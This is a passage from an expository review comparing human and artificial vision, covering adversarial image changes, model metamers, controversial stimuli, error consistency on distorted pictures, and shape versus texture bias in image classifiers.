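Fooling people half the time took over 100 times as much change as fooling the networks, measured by mean squared error. Mean squared error squares every difference, so in Euclidean length the ratio is about 19 for turning human faces into monkey faces and 11 for the reverse. Yuan and colleagues say even these ratios probably overstate the gap, because they could optimise the changes much better for networks than for people. The networks were harder to fool than people when noise was altered to look like a human face. People readily saw a face in faintly altered noise, while the networks needed more change than replacing the noise with a photograph of a face would have taken. But the networks had to rank "human face" above 1,000 other labels, while people only had to choose between "face" and "not a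 face".

The network that Yuan and colleagues fitted to neurons had no adversarial training. Guo and colleagues started from a robust network and fitted it to 21 recording sites in one monkey's IT, each picking up several neighbouring neurons. They computed the image changes that should affect each site most, showed the changed images to the monkey, and refitted the network to the responses before the next day's session. The attacks became much stronger over six days. For changes of length 1, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7 times between the second day and the last.

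They defined a site's sensitivity at a budget ε as

the average over pictures x of max |r(x + δ) − r(x)|, divided by σ,

where r is the site's firing rate, the maximum is over all changes δ within the budget, and σ is the standard deviation of r over ordinary pictures. Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare a neuron, which fires so many times a second, with a unit in a network, whose output has no natural scale. Units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons. Units in two robust networks were slightly *less* sensitive than the neurons. The true gap could be larger still, since Guo and colleagues had full access to the networks and could attack the neurons only through an approximate model.

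Neurons in IT respond more strongly to some kinds of object than to others, and a very small change to a picture could overturn this preference. One site responded weakly to pictures of dogs, but a change of length 2.5 made them as effective as pictures from its preferred category. The average length needed across 17 sites was 4.0, close to the largest change the crocodile conjecture covers. At a length of 10, the altered pictures drove the neurons to 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for their preferred categories, though the pictures usually didn't look like those categories. People could hardly see the smallest changes. When asked whether two pictures shown in quick succession were identical, they were right 51% of the time at a length of 1, where guessing gives 50%.

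It seems odd that neurons this sensitive support such stable perception. Guo and colleagues suggest that recognition may be less robust than people assume, or that the brain corrects the errors by combining many neurons. The attacks targeted one site at a time, but an animal uses many sites to recognise an object, and a network's answer likewise depends on all the units in its last layer. The comparison therefore shows that individual neural sites and network units are similarly sensitive, but not whether the whole systems are.

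Later experiments changed the activity of several neural sites at once. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, worked with three monkeys and usually about ten sites. On the first day they fitted a robust network to the neurons' responses to ordinary pictures. On the second day they showed new pictures, altered to raise the activity of chosen sites without changing the others. One site that normally fired between 54 and 294 times a second reached an average of 514, while its neighbours' activity changed little.

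Across four experiments with more complicated target patterns, activity moved in the intended direction by an average of 2.7 standard deviations, compared with a range of about 4 between the weakest and strongest responses to ordinary pictures. Unintended movement was about 2.6 times smaller. These averages somewhat overstate how well the method works, because in three of the four experiments, eight of the ten patterns were the ones the network predicted would be easiest to produce. The network also predicted stronger effects than the neurons showed. Some of that shortfall may come from how the network was matched to the neurons. In a simulation that replaced the monkey's neurons with units from the same network, the ratio of intended to unintended movement was five times lower than predicted, even when the matching used as many pictures as ImageNet provides.

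The researchers could barely tell the altered pictures from the originals, but they didn't test what the monkeys or other people perceived. They suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept. If so, a change can strongly affect these neurons without altering what the animal sees, and the sensitivity of IT is weak evidence about whether the animal would misidentify anything. Both monkey studies do show that robust networks model IT well enough for researchers to find tiny image changes that affect it. Guo and colleagues did not find such changes using random noise or blended pictures.

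### Pictures that a network treats as identical

Adversarial examples reveal differences that affect a network's output but don't matter to people. A network can also be insensitive to a difference that is obvious to a person. Adversarial training doesn't directly address this second mismatch, because it only makes a network insensitive to more changes.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether networks ignore the same differences between stimuli that people do. Psychologists use the word "metamers" for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is the equivalent for a network. To make one, Feather and colleagues recorded the activity that a photograph produced at one stage of a network,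 then used gradients to adjust random noise until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. Every later stage depends only on this one, so the network gives both pictures the same label. If the network ignores only what people ignore, a person should be able to name the object in the metamer too.

People chose from 16 categories. Metamers from the early stages of a network were easy to recognise, but recognition fell from stage to stage, and for ten ordinary networks it was close to chance at the last stages. Many metamers from the late stages look like static. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave the same result, with metamers that sound like noise. Networks trained on pictures without labels did too, so training on category labels is not the cause.

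Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise in every vision network tested, while training with random noise of the same strength did not. But people still recognised metamers from the networks' late stages less well than ordinary photographs. Greater robustness did not reliably make metamers more recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two was 0.31, which could be chance. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet people found one's metamers much easier to recognise than the other's.

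A single unrecognisable metamer proves a mismatch with human vision, but the recognition scores depend partly on which metamers the search finds. A network that ignores much of the information in a photograph has an enormous number of metamers for it, and a search that starts from static tends to end at one that still looks like static. When Feather and colleagues made the search favour smooth images, people recognised an ordinary network's metamers better, though not as well as a robust network's.

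How well people recognised a network's metamers closely tracked how well other networks recognised them. Each network seems to be insensitive to some differences between images that both people and other networks detect. Metamers are therefore good evidence that a given network differs from people, but much of what they reveal is specific to that network rather than a general difference between artificial and human vision.

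### Pictures on which two networks disagree

An attack on one network needs a correct label for the picture, which becomes doubtful as the changes to the picture grow. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoid this problem by using two networks. A controversial stimulus is a picture that two networks confidently put in different classes. A person's answer can't agree with both, so every such picture is evidence against at least one of the networks as a model of human vision.

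To find a picture that network A sees as a 7 and network B sees as a 3, they start from noise and follow the gradient to increase the score

min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) },

where p_A(7) is the probability A gives to the presence of a 7. If A gives 0.95 to 7 and 0.02 to 3, and B gives 0.90 to 3 and 0.15 to 7, the score is the smallest of 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.85, which is 0.85. They accepted pictures that scored at least 0.75.

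Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these pictures and 100 ordinary images of digits. They could also say that there was no digit. When both networks were ordinary classifiers, the pictures were mostly meaningless to people, which counts against both networks. One of these networks had been trained on many pictures that were not digits and still detected digits in the meaningless ones, so the lack of a "none of these" option can't fully explain such errors. When one of the two was adversarially trained with a Euclidean budget, the pictures contained traces of a digit, and people tended to see the same digit that the adversarially trained network detected.

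The best predictor of people's ratings was a model that learns what pictures of each digit look like and picks the digit that could best have produced a given picture. It outperformed both kinds of classifier. A related hybrid did best on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Neither model fully accounted for people's ratings.

Reznik and colleagues applied the method to much larger robust networks in November 2026. To avoid meaningless pictures, they searched only among the outputs of an image generator trained on photographs, because those outputs nearly always contain something like an object. They compared four networks in all six pairings, using eight classes such as lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship, which produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people judged 168 pictures each, choosing between the two labels the paired networks had given.

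On pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of the other people who saw the same picture predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' scores had to average 50% however human-like the networks were, because each picture set two of them against each other and all four took part in equally many pictures. If one network calls a picture a lion, the other calls it a race car, and eight people out of ten say "lion", the first network scores 80% and the second 20%. Any other split of the votes also gives the two networks an average of 50%.

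The design allows one network to do better than its rivals. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's preferences, that network reached 85.5% to 87.9%. So the real result shows that none of the four is clearly closer to people than the others, even for the pictures on which all ten viewers agreed. It doesn't show how far the four as a group are from people.

In a fairer test, Reznik and colleagues ran the same 1,008 pictures through 17 other robust networks, which played no part in making the pictures and so have no fixed average. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average (ranging from 60.7% to 73.2% across networks), while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, a difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Guessing would give 50% agreement, so the networks got a little over half of the way from chance to the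 level of another person. Larger or more robust networks did not do reliably better.

This is solid evidence for the error claim, but on pictures that robustness to small changes has little bearing on. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of its training photographs, and the generated pictures can lie well outside that distance. The comparison also favours people, because the search picked pictures that divide robust networks, so other robust networks are likely to split over them too, and nobody searched for pictures that divide people. The 17 networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, no more than they agreed with people. If they shared one non-human way of telling lions from race cars, they would agree with each other much more often.

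The result is also compatible with Gaziv and colleagues' success in steering people's answers. A network can share enough features with people to turn a dog into something they call a cat, and still place the boundary between the two categories differently. The studies also used different kinds of training. All four networks that made Reznik and colleagues' pictures were trained with a max-norm budget of 4/255, while the network that changed people's answers most in Gaziv and colleagues' study was trained with a Euclidean one. When Gaziv and colleagues tried networks trained under the max norm, the effect on people was significantly weaker. Reznik and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of robustness would bring a network closer to human judgements. They did not test any ordinary networks on their pictures, so their experiment doesn't show how much adversarial training had already helped.

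## Recognising distorted images: people and networks side by side

Experimenters can blur photographs or add random noise, show the same distorted photographs to people and networks, and compare their answers picture by picture. Unlike the pictures that Reznik and colleagues searched for, these distortions are not chosen to exploit networks' weaknesses.

Most later studies follow the design of *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). ImageNet has 1,000 labels, including over a hundred breeds of dog, but a person who sees a dog normally just says "dog". The researchers therefore grouped some of the labels into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car, bottle and chair. Each person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a burst of noise (a mask) for another 200, and clicked on one of the 16 categories. A network's answer was the category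 whose labels had the highest total probability. The short exposure and the mask were meant to limit feedback in the brain, as in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues.

There were twelve experiments, most with a different distortion. Low-pass filtering blurs a picture, and high-pass filtering keeps only fine detail such as edges. Uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel's brightness. Other distortions lowered the contrast, rotated the picture or scrambled parts of it. Most experiments had only five or six participants, but people gave 82,880 answers in all, an average of over a thousand per person per experiment.

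The three networks, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, had been trained on ordinary photographs. They did about as well as people on pictures in greyscale or false colours. People did better on everything else, slightly at low contrast and much better with noise, blur or rotation. As the pictures got harder, people kept using all 16 categories about equally often, while the networks increasingly chose just a few. With strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every picture as a bottle.

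### Training on one kind of noise

The networks might simply have lacked training on distorted images, so Geirhos and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on such images. A network trained on one distortion recognised images with that distortion far more accurately than people did, so the design of the network was not the obstacle.

But training on one distortion seldom helped with others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored at chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to a person. Training on many distortions at once did not solve the problem. Two networks each learned to handle eight kinds of picture, with one of the two kinds of noise left out. On the missing noise they got 11% to 14% right, compared with 6.25% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

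This result supports the extension claim less strongly than it seems to. A person who could recognise pictures through one kind of noise would surely manage the other, but nobody in the experiment tested this by training people on one kind and testing them on another. The participants had also seen rain, snow and dim light all their lives. Geirhos and colleagues reply that people had never met many of these exact distortions, and that someone who has never seen confetti can still recognise objects at a carnival parade. That is a good reason to think people generalise widely from their own experience, but it doesn't show how they would generalise from the images the network was trained on.

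### More accurate networks

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 17 sets of pictures, including sketches and silhouettes, and to networks with far more training data. Wichmann and Geirhos report that networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to people in accuracy, and two of them did better overall, but none came close on blurred pictures.

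The newer networks may have improved only because they had already seen such distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that picture collections gathered from the web contain plenty of blur and noise, so they invented six distortions that hardly ever occur there. For example, one rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. Nineteen people had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and earned a bonus for doing well. The best models still matched or outperformed the best people.

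So familiarity with the distortions can't fully explain the improvement. The size of any lead is less informative, because Li and colleagues chose the strength of each distortion. They set the top level so that either people or one particular network could only guess.

People and networks that are equally accurate may still find different pictures hard. As Klein and colleagues describe the 2021 results, people tended to miss the same pictures as other people, and networks the same pictures as other networks, but the two groups' errors overlapped much less.

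### Measuring error consistency

Two observers will miss some of the same pictures by chance, and the less accurate they are, the more often this will happen. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed a measure in 2020 that allows for this. Error consistency is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

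p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose that both are right 80% of the time. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 4%, for an expected agreement of 0.68. If they are in fact both right on 70 pictures out of 100 and both wrong on 10, their observed agreement is 0.80, and

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

The two observers share 10 errors, where chance predicts 4. A κ of 1 means they miss exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means they share no more errors than chance predicts. The measure ignores what the wrong answers are, so two observers who misclassify the same picture of a cat count as agreeing even if one says "dog" and the other says "truck".

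The highest possible κ depends on how similar the two observers' accuracies are. If one observer is right 95% of the time and the other 70%, they can share at most 5 errors in 100 pictures. Their agreement is then at most 0.75, the expected agreement is 0.68, and κ cannot exceed 0.22. A network that is much more accurate than people will therefore get a low score however similar its processing is. Klein and colleagues don't regard this as a fault, since observers with very different accuracies are less alike.

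They warn against using κ when observers make hardly any errors. If two observers see 99 pictures and are both right on 96, both wrong on one, and each alone wrong on one other, their κ is 0.49. One more picture that both get wrong raises it to 0.66. If the observers had been right about half the time, one more shared error would hardly have changed κ. Near chance accuracy, most correct answers are lucky guesses, which fall on different pictures for different observers, so κ drops towards zero whatever the two have in common. Experimenters therefore have to distort the pictures enough to cause errors but not so much that people are guessing.

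The score also depends on which pictures are used. When Klein and colleagues compared two networks on undistorted ImageNet photographs, the κ between them was 0.67 on photographs reserved for testing and 0 on photographs from the training set. The 2018 and 2021 experiments both used training photographs, which many of the networks had already seen with their labels. This probably matters little for the distorted versions, because training and test photographs gave almost the same results under strong noise or blur.

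*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models on the 17 sets. People were right 72% of the time, and the average κ between two people was 0.43. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was right 78% of the time, but its κ with people was only 0.28. The difference in overall accuracy can't explain this low κ, since two observers who are right 72% and 78% of the time could reach a κ of 0.84. The true limit is somewhat lower, because the accuracies differ more on some distortions than on others.

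### Less time to look

Networks predict the activity of neurons in the visual brain quite well, so it is puzzling that they make different errors from people. Klein and colleagues set out to test one possible explanation, that networks are good models of the first sweep of signals through the visual system, and that people's answers diverge later, as feedback and memory come into play. If so, people who have less time should make errors more like a network's.

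Klein and colleagues showed people noisy, blurred and undistorted pictures for between 8.3 and 267 milliseconds, followed by a mask. People then had to touch one of eight symbols within 800 milliseconds of the picture disappearing. Their median response time, measured from when the picture appeared, was 694 milliseconds, which was 169 milliseconds faster than in the 2021 experiments. Ten networks classified the same pictures.

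People who saw a picture for 17 milliseconds were right about 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. At 267 milliseconds, they were right on 91% of noisy pictures and 87% of blurred ones. Their consistency with the networks was about zero at 8.3 milliseconds, when they were guessing. It rose with viewing time, with no early peak, and never exceeded 0.4. From 17 milliseconds on, people were more consistent with one another than with the networks.

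The shortest exposures are a weaker test than they seem. If a person is right 40% of the time and a network is right 85% of the time, roughly as the more modern networks were, the κ between them cannot exceed 0.21, even if the network is a perfect model of early vision. This limit rises as the person's accuracy approaches the network's, so longer exposures give better evidence, though they also leave more time for later processing.

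Feedback could also have played a part throughout. People needed 367 milliseconds to touch a symbol that was already highlighted, which leaves about 300 milliseconds for seeing and deciding. Signals take about 100 milliseconds to reach the inferior temporal cortex, so feedback may have had up to 200 milliseconds to act. The experiment makes a late origin less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Another approach is to give the networks feedback. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, compared nine recurrent networks, which have feedback or sideways connections, with six networks that have neither. The pictures showed objects that were partly hidden, partly deleted, scrambled or set against clutter. More than 200 people saw each picture for 50 milliseconds, with or without a mask. The mask made people less accurate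 on the harder kinds of picture but had no significant effect on the easier ones, which suggests that people rely on feedback when a picture is hard.

Recurrence did not make the networks more human-like. Larger networks were more accurate, and the distortions that were hard for them were more similar to those that were hard for people, but recurrent networks had no advantage over others of similar size. Maniquet and colleagues also compared which categories people and networks mistook for one another. Among the recurrent networks, the larger ones matched people's confusions less well (r = −0.84). VGG-16, a large network with an older design and no recurrence, matched them best.

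These networks were fairly small, and their recurrent connections only crudely imitate the brain's. Maniquet and colleagues don't conclude that feedback is unimportant in people. But the errors of people and networks did not become more alike when the networks were given feedback connections or when people had less time for feedback processing.

### Blurring what the network sees

If the difference between people and networks arises early, it may begin with what reaches the brain. The eye blurs fine detail, and the first stages of processing remove more of it, especially in a brief glimpse, whereas a network receives every pixel. Wolff and colleagues blurred the pictures before giving them to the networks, without retraining them, but still used people's answers to the unblurred versions.

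| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 72% | 0.43 |
| ViT-22B, a very large classifier | 80% | 0.26 |
| OpenCLIP | 78% | 0.28 |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 71% | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged again | 75% | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 72% | 0.37 |

Blurring the images removed 0.09 of the 0.15 gap between OpenCLIP's consistency with people and people's consistency with each other. It also made almost all of the other networks more consistent with people, up to a point, after which more blur made them less consistent. Imagen held the previous record, which some researchers attributed to its having learned to generate pictures rather than only to label them. But Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, and doing the same for OpenCLIP raised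 its score above Imagen's.

Wolff and colleagues picked the amount of blur that gave the best results on the benchmark, so they may have tuned the networks to the test. However, a filter designed without using the benchmark's pictures gave a κ of 0.365, almost as high as the best blur. It was based on Donald Kelly's 1979 measurements of how much contrast people need to see stripes of different widths, depending on how quickly the stripes change. A more flexible filter reached 0.38, but Wolff and colleagues had fitted it to the same pictures and human answers they scored it on.

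So a good part of the difference in errors seems to come from the network using detail that people couldn't make out in 200 milliseconds. That supports the feature claim, but it is poor evidence for the extension claim, since a person who could see the same detail might use it too. The result also applies only to brief glimpses. People can see finer detail with more time, and Wolff and colleagues didn't test which filter would be best then.

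The rest of the gap may be larger than the table suggests, because the usual human ceiling of κ = 0.43 is a useful benchmark but not a limit. Each person makes some errors that others don't share, so a network that captured only what people have in common could agree with them better than they agree with one another. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible κ is 0.674, for an observer who is right 67% of the time.

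Training objectives can also make a difference, alongside blurring. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept a network's design and data the same and varied only the balance between learning to label pictures and learning what pictures look like. Networks trained on a mixture of the two were more consistent with people on distorted pictures than networks trained on either alone, but less consistent than Imagen, which had much more training data.

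### Distortions ranked by how hard people find them

An average over many distortions can hide large differences between them. It is also unclear how to compare one distortion with another, since a given amount of blur has no natural equivalent in noise. Xu and colleagues used people's accuracy as the common scale. They took the human answers to 14 of the 17 sets and converted each accuracy a into its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. Each distortion at each strength then gets the score

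Δ = (mean logit with the distortion − mean logit without it) / standard deviation without it.

On undistorted pictures the mean logit was 2.14, equivalent to about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowers people's accuracy to 70% gives a logit of 0.85, so its score is (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −4.6. Blur and noise with the same score make pictures equally hard for people to recognise.

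The scores fell into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near, far and extreme. In the extreme group, people did no better than chance, so comparing errors there is pointless, though earlier averages sometimes included such pictures. In the near group, people tended to miss the same pictures and often gave the same wrong answer, as if the distortion had made the object look like a specific different object. In the far group, errors varied more from person to person.

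Xu and colleagues then tested 31 models. Besides error consistency, they measured how often two observers who both missed a picture chose the same wrong category. They averaged the two measures and divided the result by the same figure for pairs of people on the same distortion. A score of 1 would mean a model resembles a person as closely as another person does.

Vision-language models did best overall, with high scores in both the near and the far group. The order of the other two families depended on the difficulty. Convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers, a type of self-attention network, in the near group but less so in the far group. (One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses this order, but the statistical tests and the discussion agree with the order given here.) The transformers were less human-like in the near group even though they were often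 the more accurate of the two.

Low accuracy partly explains the convolutional networks' low scores in the far group. On heavily blurred or noisy pictures, their error consistency with people was close to zero, as expected from an observer that is guessing. The reason for the vision-language models' success is also unclear. They were trained on far larger collections of pictures than the convolutional networks and most of the transformers, so the data, rather than the language, may explain their results. Klein and colleagues, who had two CLIP models among their ten networks, found no clear link between a network's training and its consistency with people, beyond the benefit of being more accurate.

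No model was consistently near the human ceiling, although in the near group several came close to people in their choice of wrong answers. Xu and colleagues base their inference about the visual features that people share on this result, and they may well be right. But people also share the same kind of eye and had the same 200 milliseconds to view each picture. Xu and colleagues didn't filter the models' pictures to allow for this, so their results don't separate a difference in the features the models use from a difference in the visual information available to them.

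### Training people and networks in the same noise

The 2018 experiments trained only the networks. Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, trained both people and networks on the same 800 noisy pictures, 50 from each of 16 categories. In each training trial, a picture slowly emerged from random noise until the person felt able to name it. The person then painted over the parts that had helped them recognise it. Before and after training, Jang and Tong measured how clear a new picture had to be for people to recognise it.

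The 20 people improved over four sessions, and the improvement carried over to pictures they had never seen. Six convolutional networks, trained only on clean photographs, did much worse than the people at first. After the networks trained on the 800 pictures, their performance no longer differed significantly from the people's.

A second experiment tested whether the learning carried over to other kinds of images. Half of the categories were animals and half were objects such as sofas, teapots and speedboats. One group of 16 people practised only on animals and another 16 only on objects. Both groups got better at the kind they had practised on but did not improve significantly on the other. The result was clearer for animals, where all 16 people improved, than for objects, where 13 of the 16 did.

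At first, unlike people, networks trained on noisy animals also improved a good deal on objects, though they improved most on animals. Jang and Tong suspected that the networks, which had never been trained on noise before, still had to learn something general about it that people had learned long ago. So they first trained the networks on moderate noise in all 16 categories, until they did about as well as people had before training. When these networks were then trained in heavy noise on only animals or only objects, the improvement was largely limited to the kind they had trained on, as it was in people.

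This comes closer to testing the extension claim than any comparison of errors. People and networks that started from similar accuracy saw the same new examples and extended what they learned about equally far. The apparent difference in how they generalise disappeared once the networks had some of the experience that people already had. The match is coarse, because Jang and Tong compared average thresholds and not which pictures each learner still got wrong. They also used only one kind of noise. The networks in 2018 failed when the noise changed, and the corresponding experiment would train people in salt-and-pepper noise and test them in uniform noise.

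## Shape, texture and training on human judgements

Blur and noise weaken many patterns in a picture at once, so they reveal little about which pattern an observer relies on. A more direct method is to use a picture in which two patterns suggest different labels. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People still see a cat. ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence, and none of its top three labels was a kind of cat.

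### Cue-conflict images

Geirhos and colleagues made these cue-conflict images by style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 of textures, such as fur or rows of bottles, to make 1,280 images in the 16 everyday categories of their earlier experiments. All four networks in the study had recognised every original object and texture. Ten people saw each image briefly and chose a category, after hearing that there was no right or wrong answer.

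Shape bias is the share of answers that follow the shape, among those that follow either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The researchers told another ten people to ignore the shape and name the texture, but these people still followed the shape about 70% of the time, according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024).

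The networks may prefer texture partly because it is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain most outlines, had the correct label among its top five for 70% of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When the patch network was retrained and tested on these pictures, its top-five accuracy was only 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached a shape bias of 81%.

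The change of cue affected how the network generalised, though not always for the better. The retrained ResNet-50 had seen none of the distortions from the 2018 experiments in training, but it handled noise, low contrast and most of the others better than the ordinary network did. It did worse on blur. On another set of 15 corruptions, such as snow, fog and image compression, its average error score was 77.3, compared with 76.7 for the ordinary network. A network trained on both the restyled and the original photographs scored 69.3. So a strong shape bias was not enough for general robustness, and the wider mix of training pictures may have mattered more.

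### Where the preference for texture comes from

The restyling experiment used the same network design throughout, so the design alone does not determine which cue a network relies on. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the cause of texture bias in ordinary training. They first trained networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using one or the other as the correct label, and found that the networks learned shape at least as easily as texture. The cleanest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, because both letters are equally recoverable from the image. AlexNet learned to name the large letter faster, and from fewer examples, than the small one.

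Hermann and colleagues then tested the effect of cropping. Designers usually train networks on random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of a photograph. A crop so small may show a cat's fur but not its outline. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Combining larger random crops with colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training raised it much more.

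| ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| All changes combined | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

They concluded that the apparent difference between people and networks may come mainly from differences in their visual data. For example, most photographs in the standard collections are well lit, while people see objects in all kinds of light. This weakens the extension claim, since the same learner relied on a different cue when trained on different pictures. The gap between 62% and 96% is still large, and nobody has trained a network on a person's visual history to see whether the rest of it would close.

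Training data may not be the only influence on shape bias. Hermann and colleagues found that the training objective had only a small effect, but in Chang Ortega and colleagues' comparison of objectives, mixed training raised shape bias to nearly 70%. Shape bias can also rise without retraining. Wolff and colleagues measured a shape bias of 60% for OpenCLIP, and it rose steadily as they blurred the test images. They attribute Imagen's shape bias of 99% to a similar loss of detail, caused by shrinking its images. A high score may therefore mean only that the images lacked fine texture by the time the network processed them.

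### Problems with the images and the score

Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Such answers made up 40% of the total for Hermann and colleagues' standard ResNet-50. Kim, Lee and colleagues point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that a model which recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one which recognises 80% and 20%. A model's shape bias can also rise because it gets worse at recognising texture.

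They also tested how clearly 88 participants could see the two cues. Agreement between participants was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. People can't choose a texture they don't recognise, so the human figure of 95.9% may reflect textures that are hard to make out as well as a preference for shape. This could also explain why people who were trying to name the texture so often failed.

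Kim and colleagues built a replacement test that shows pure shapes and pure textures separately and scores how high a model ranks the correct label among all labels. ResNet-50's preference for texture falls from 0.77 to 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference. Adversarial training, which seemed to increase shape bias on the old images, has no significant effect on the new ones. But the shapes and textures come from different classes, chosen because one cue identifies them well, such as hourglasses for shape and strawberries for texture. A score of 0.49 means the network recognises hourglasses by shape about as well as strawberries by texture, but doesn't show which cue the network would rely on if one object had both.

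### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise further objections. In the cue-conflict images, the texture fills the background as well as the object, so it takes up a larger share of the picture. The texture also carries colour and pieces of outline. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on small silhouettes of the categories, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

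Their main objection is to the forced choice itself. Choosing between two cues is different from losing one. Suppose a classifier gives a category 2 points for a matching shape and 3 for a matching texture, then picks the category with the highest total.

- For an ordinary cat, "cat" gets 5 points.
- For a cat with elephant skin, "cat" gets 2 and "elephant" gets 3, so the answer is "elephant".
- For a cat with its texture removed, "cat" gets 2 and everything else gets 0, so the answer is still "cat".

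This classifier has a shape bias of 0%, yet it can still classify images when texture is removed entirely. Cue-conflict tests measure which cue an observer follows when shape and texture indicate different classes, while removal tests measure how much an observer needs a cue, so neither result can be inferred from the other.

Burgert and colleagues used 800 photographs in the 16 categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffling the squares. A 3 by 3 grid destroys the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds and chose a category from a list of words rather than silhouettes. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each observer's own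 accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| Observer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

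The 6 by 6 shuffle reduced the performance of every observer in the table by far the most. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this dependence.

The comparison between shape and texture is uneven, however, because by the study's own measures, smoothing of about this strength leaves half of the texture in a picture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. A network would probably lose more accuracy if the filter removed as much texture as the shuffle removes shape. Comparing observers on the same alteration is safer. People lost 2% of their accuracy when pictures were smoothed and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so the network seems to need texture much more than people do, though some of its loss may come from not having been trained on smoothed photographs.

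The evidence that CLIP uses different cues from people is much weaker. Its accuracy is within about three percentage points of people's in every column, although the alterations are coarse and a model can match people's accuracy while making different errors.

### Larger models and other cues

Kim and colleagues also found a preference for shape in OpenCLIP and in DINOv2, a large vision model trained without text. Language may still help, since *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding it to the training of small image networks moved them from texture towards shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, asking vision-language models for the shape or the texture changed their answers, but rarely by enough to overturn their usual preference. People had similar trouble when they had to ignore the shape.

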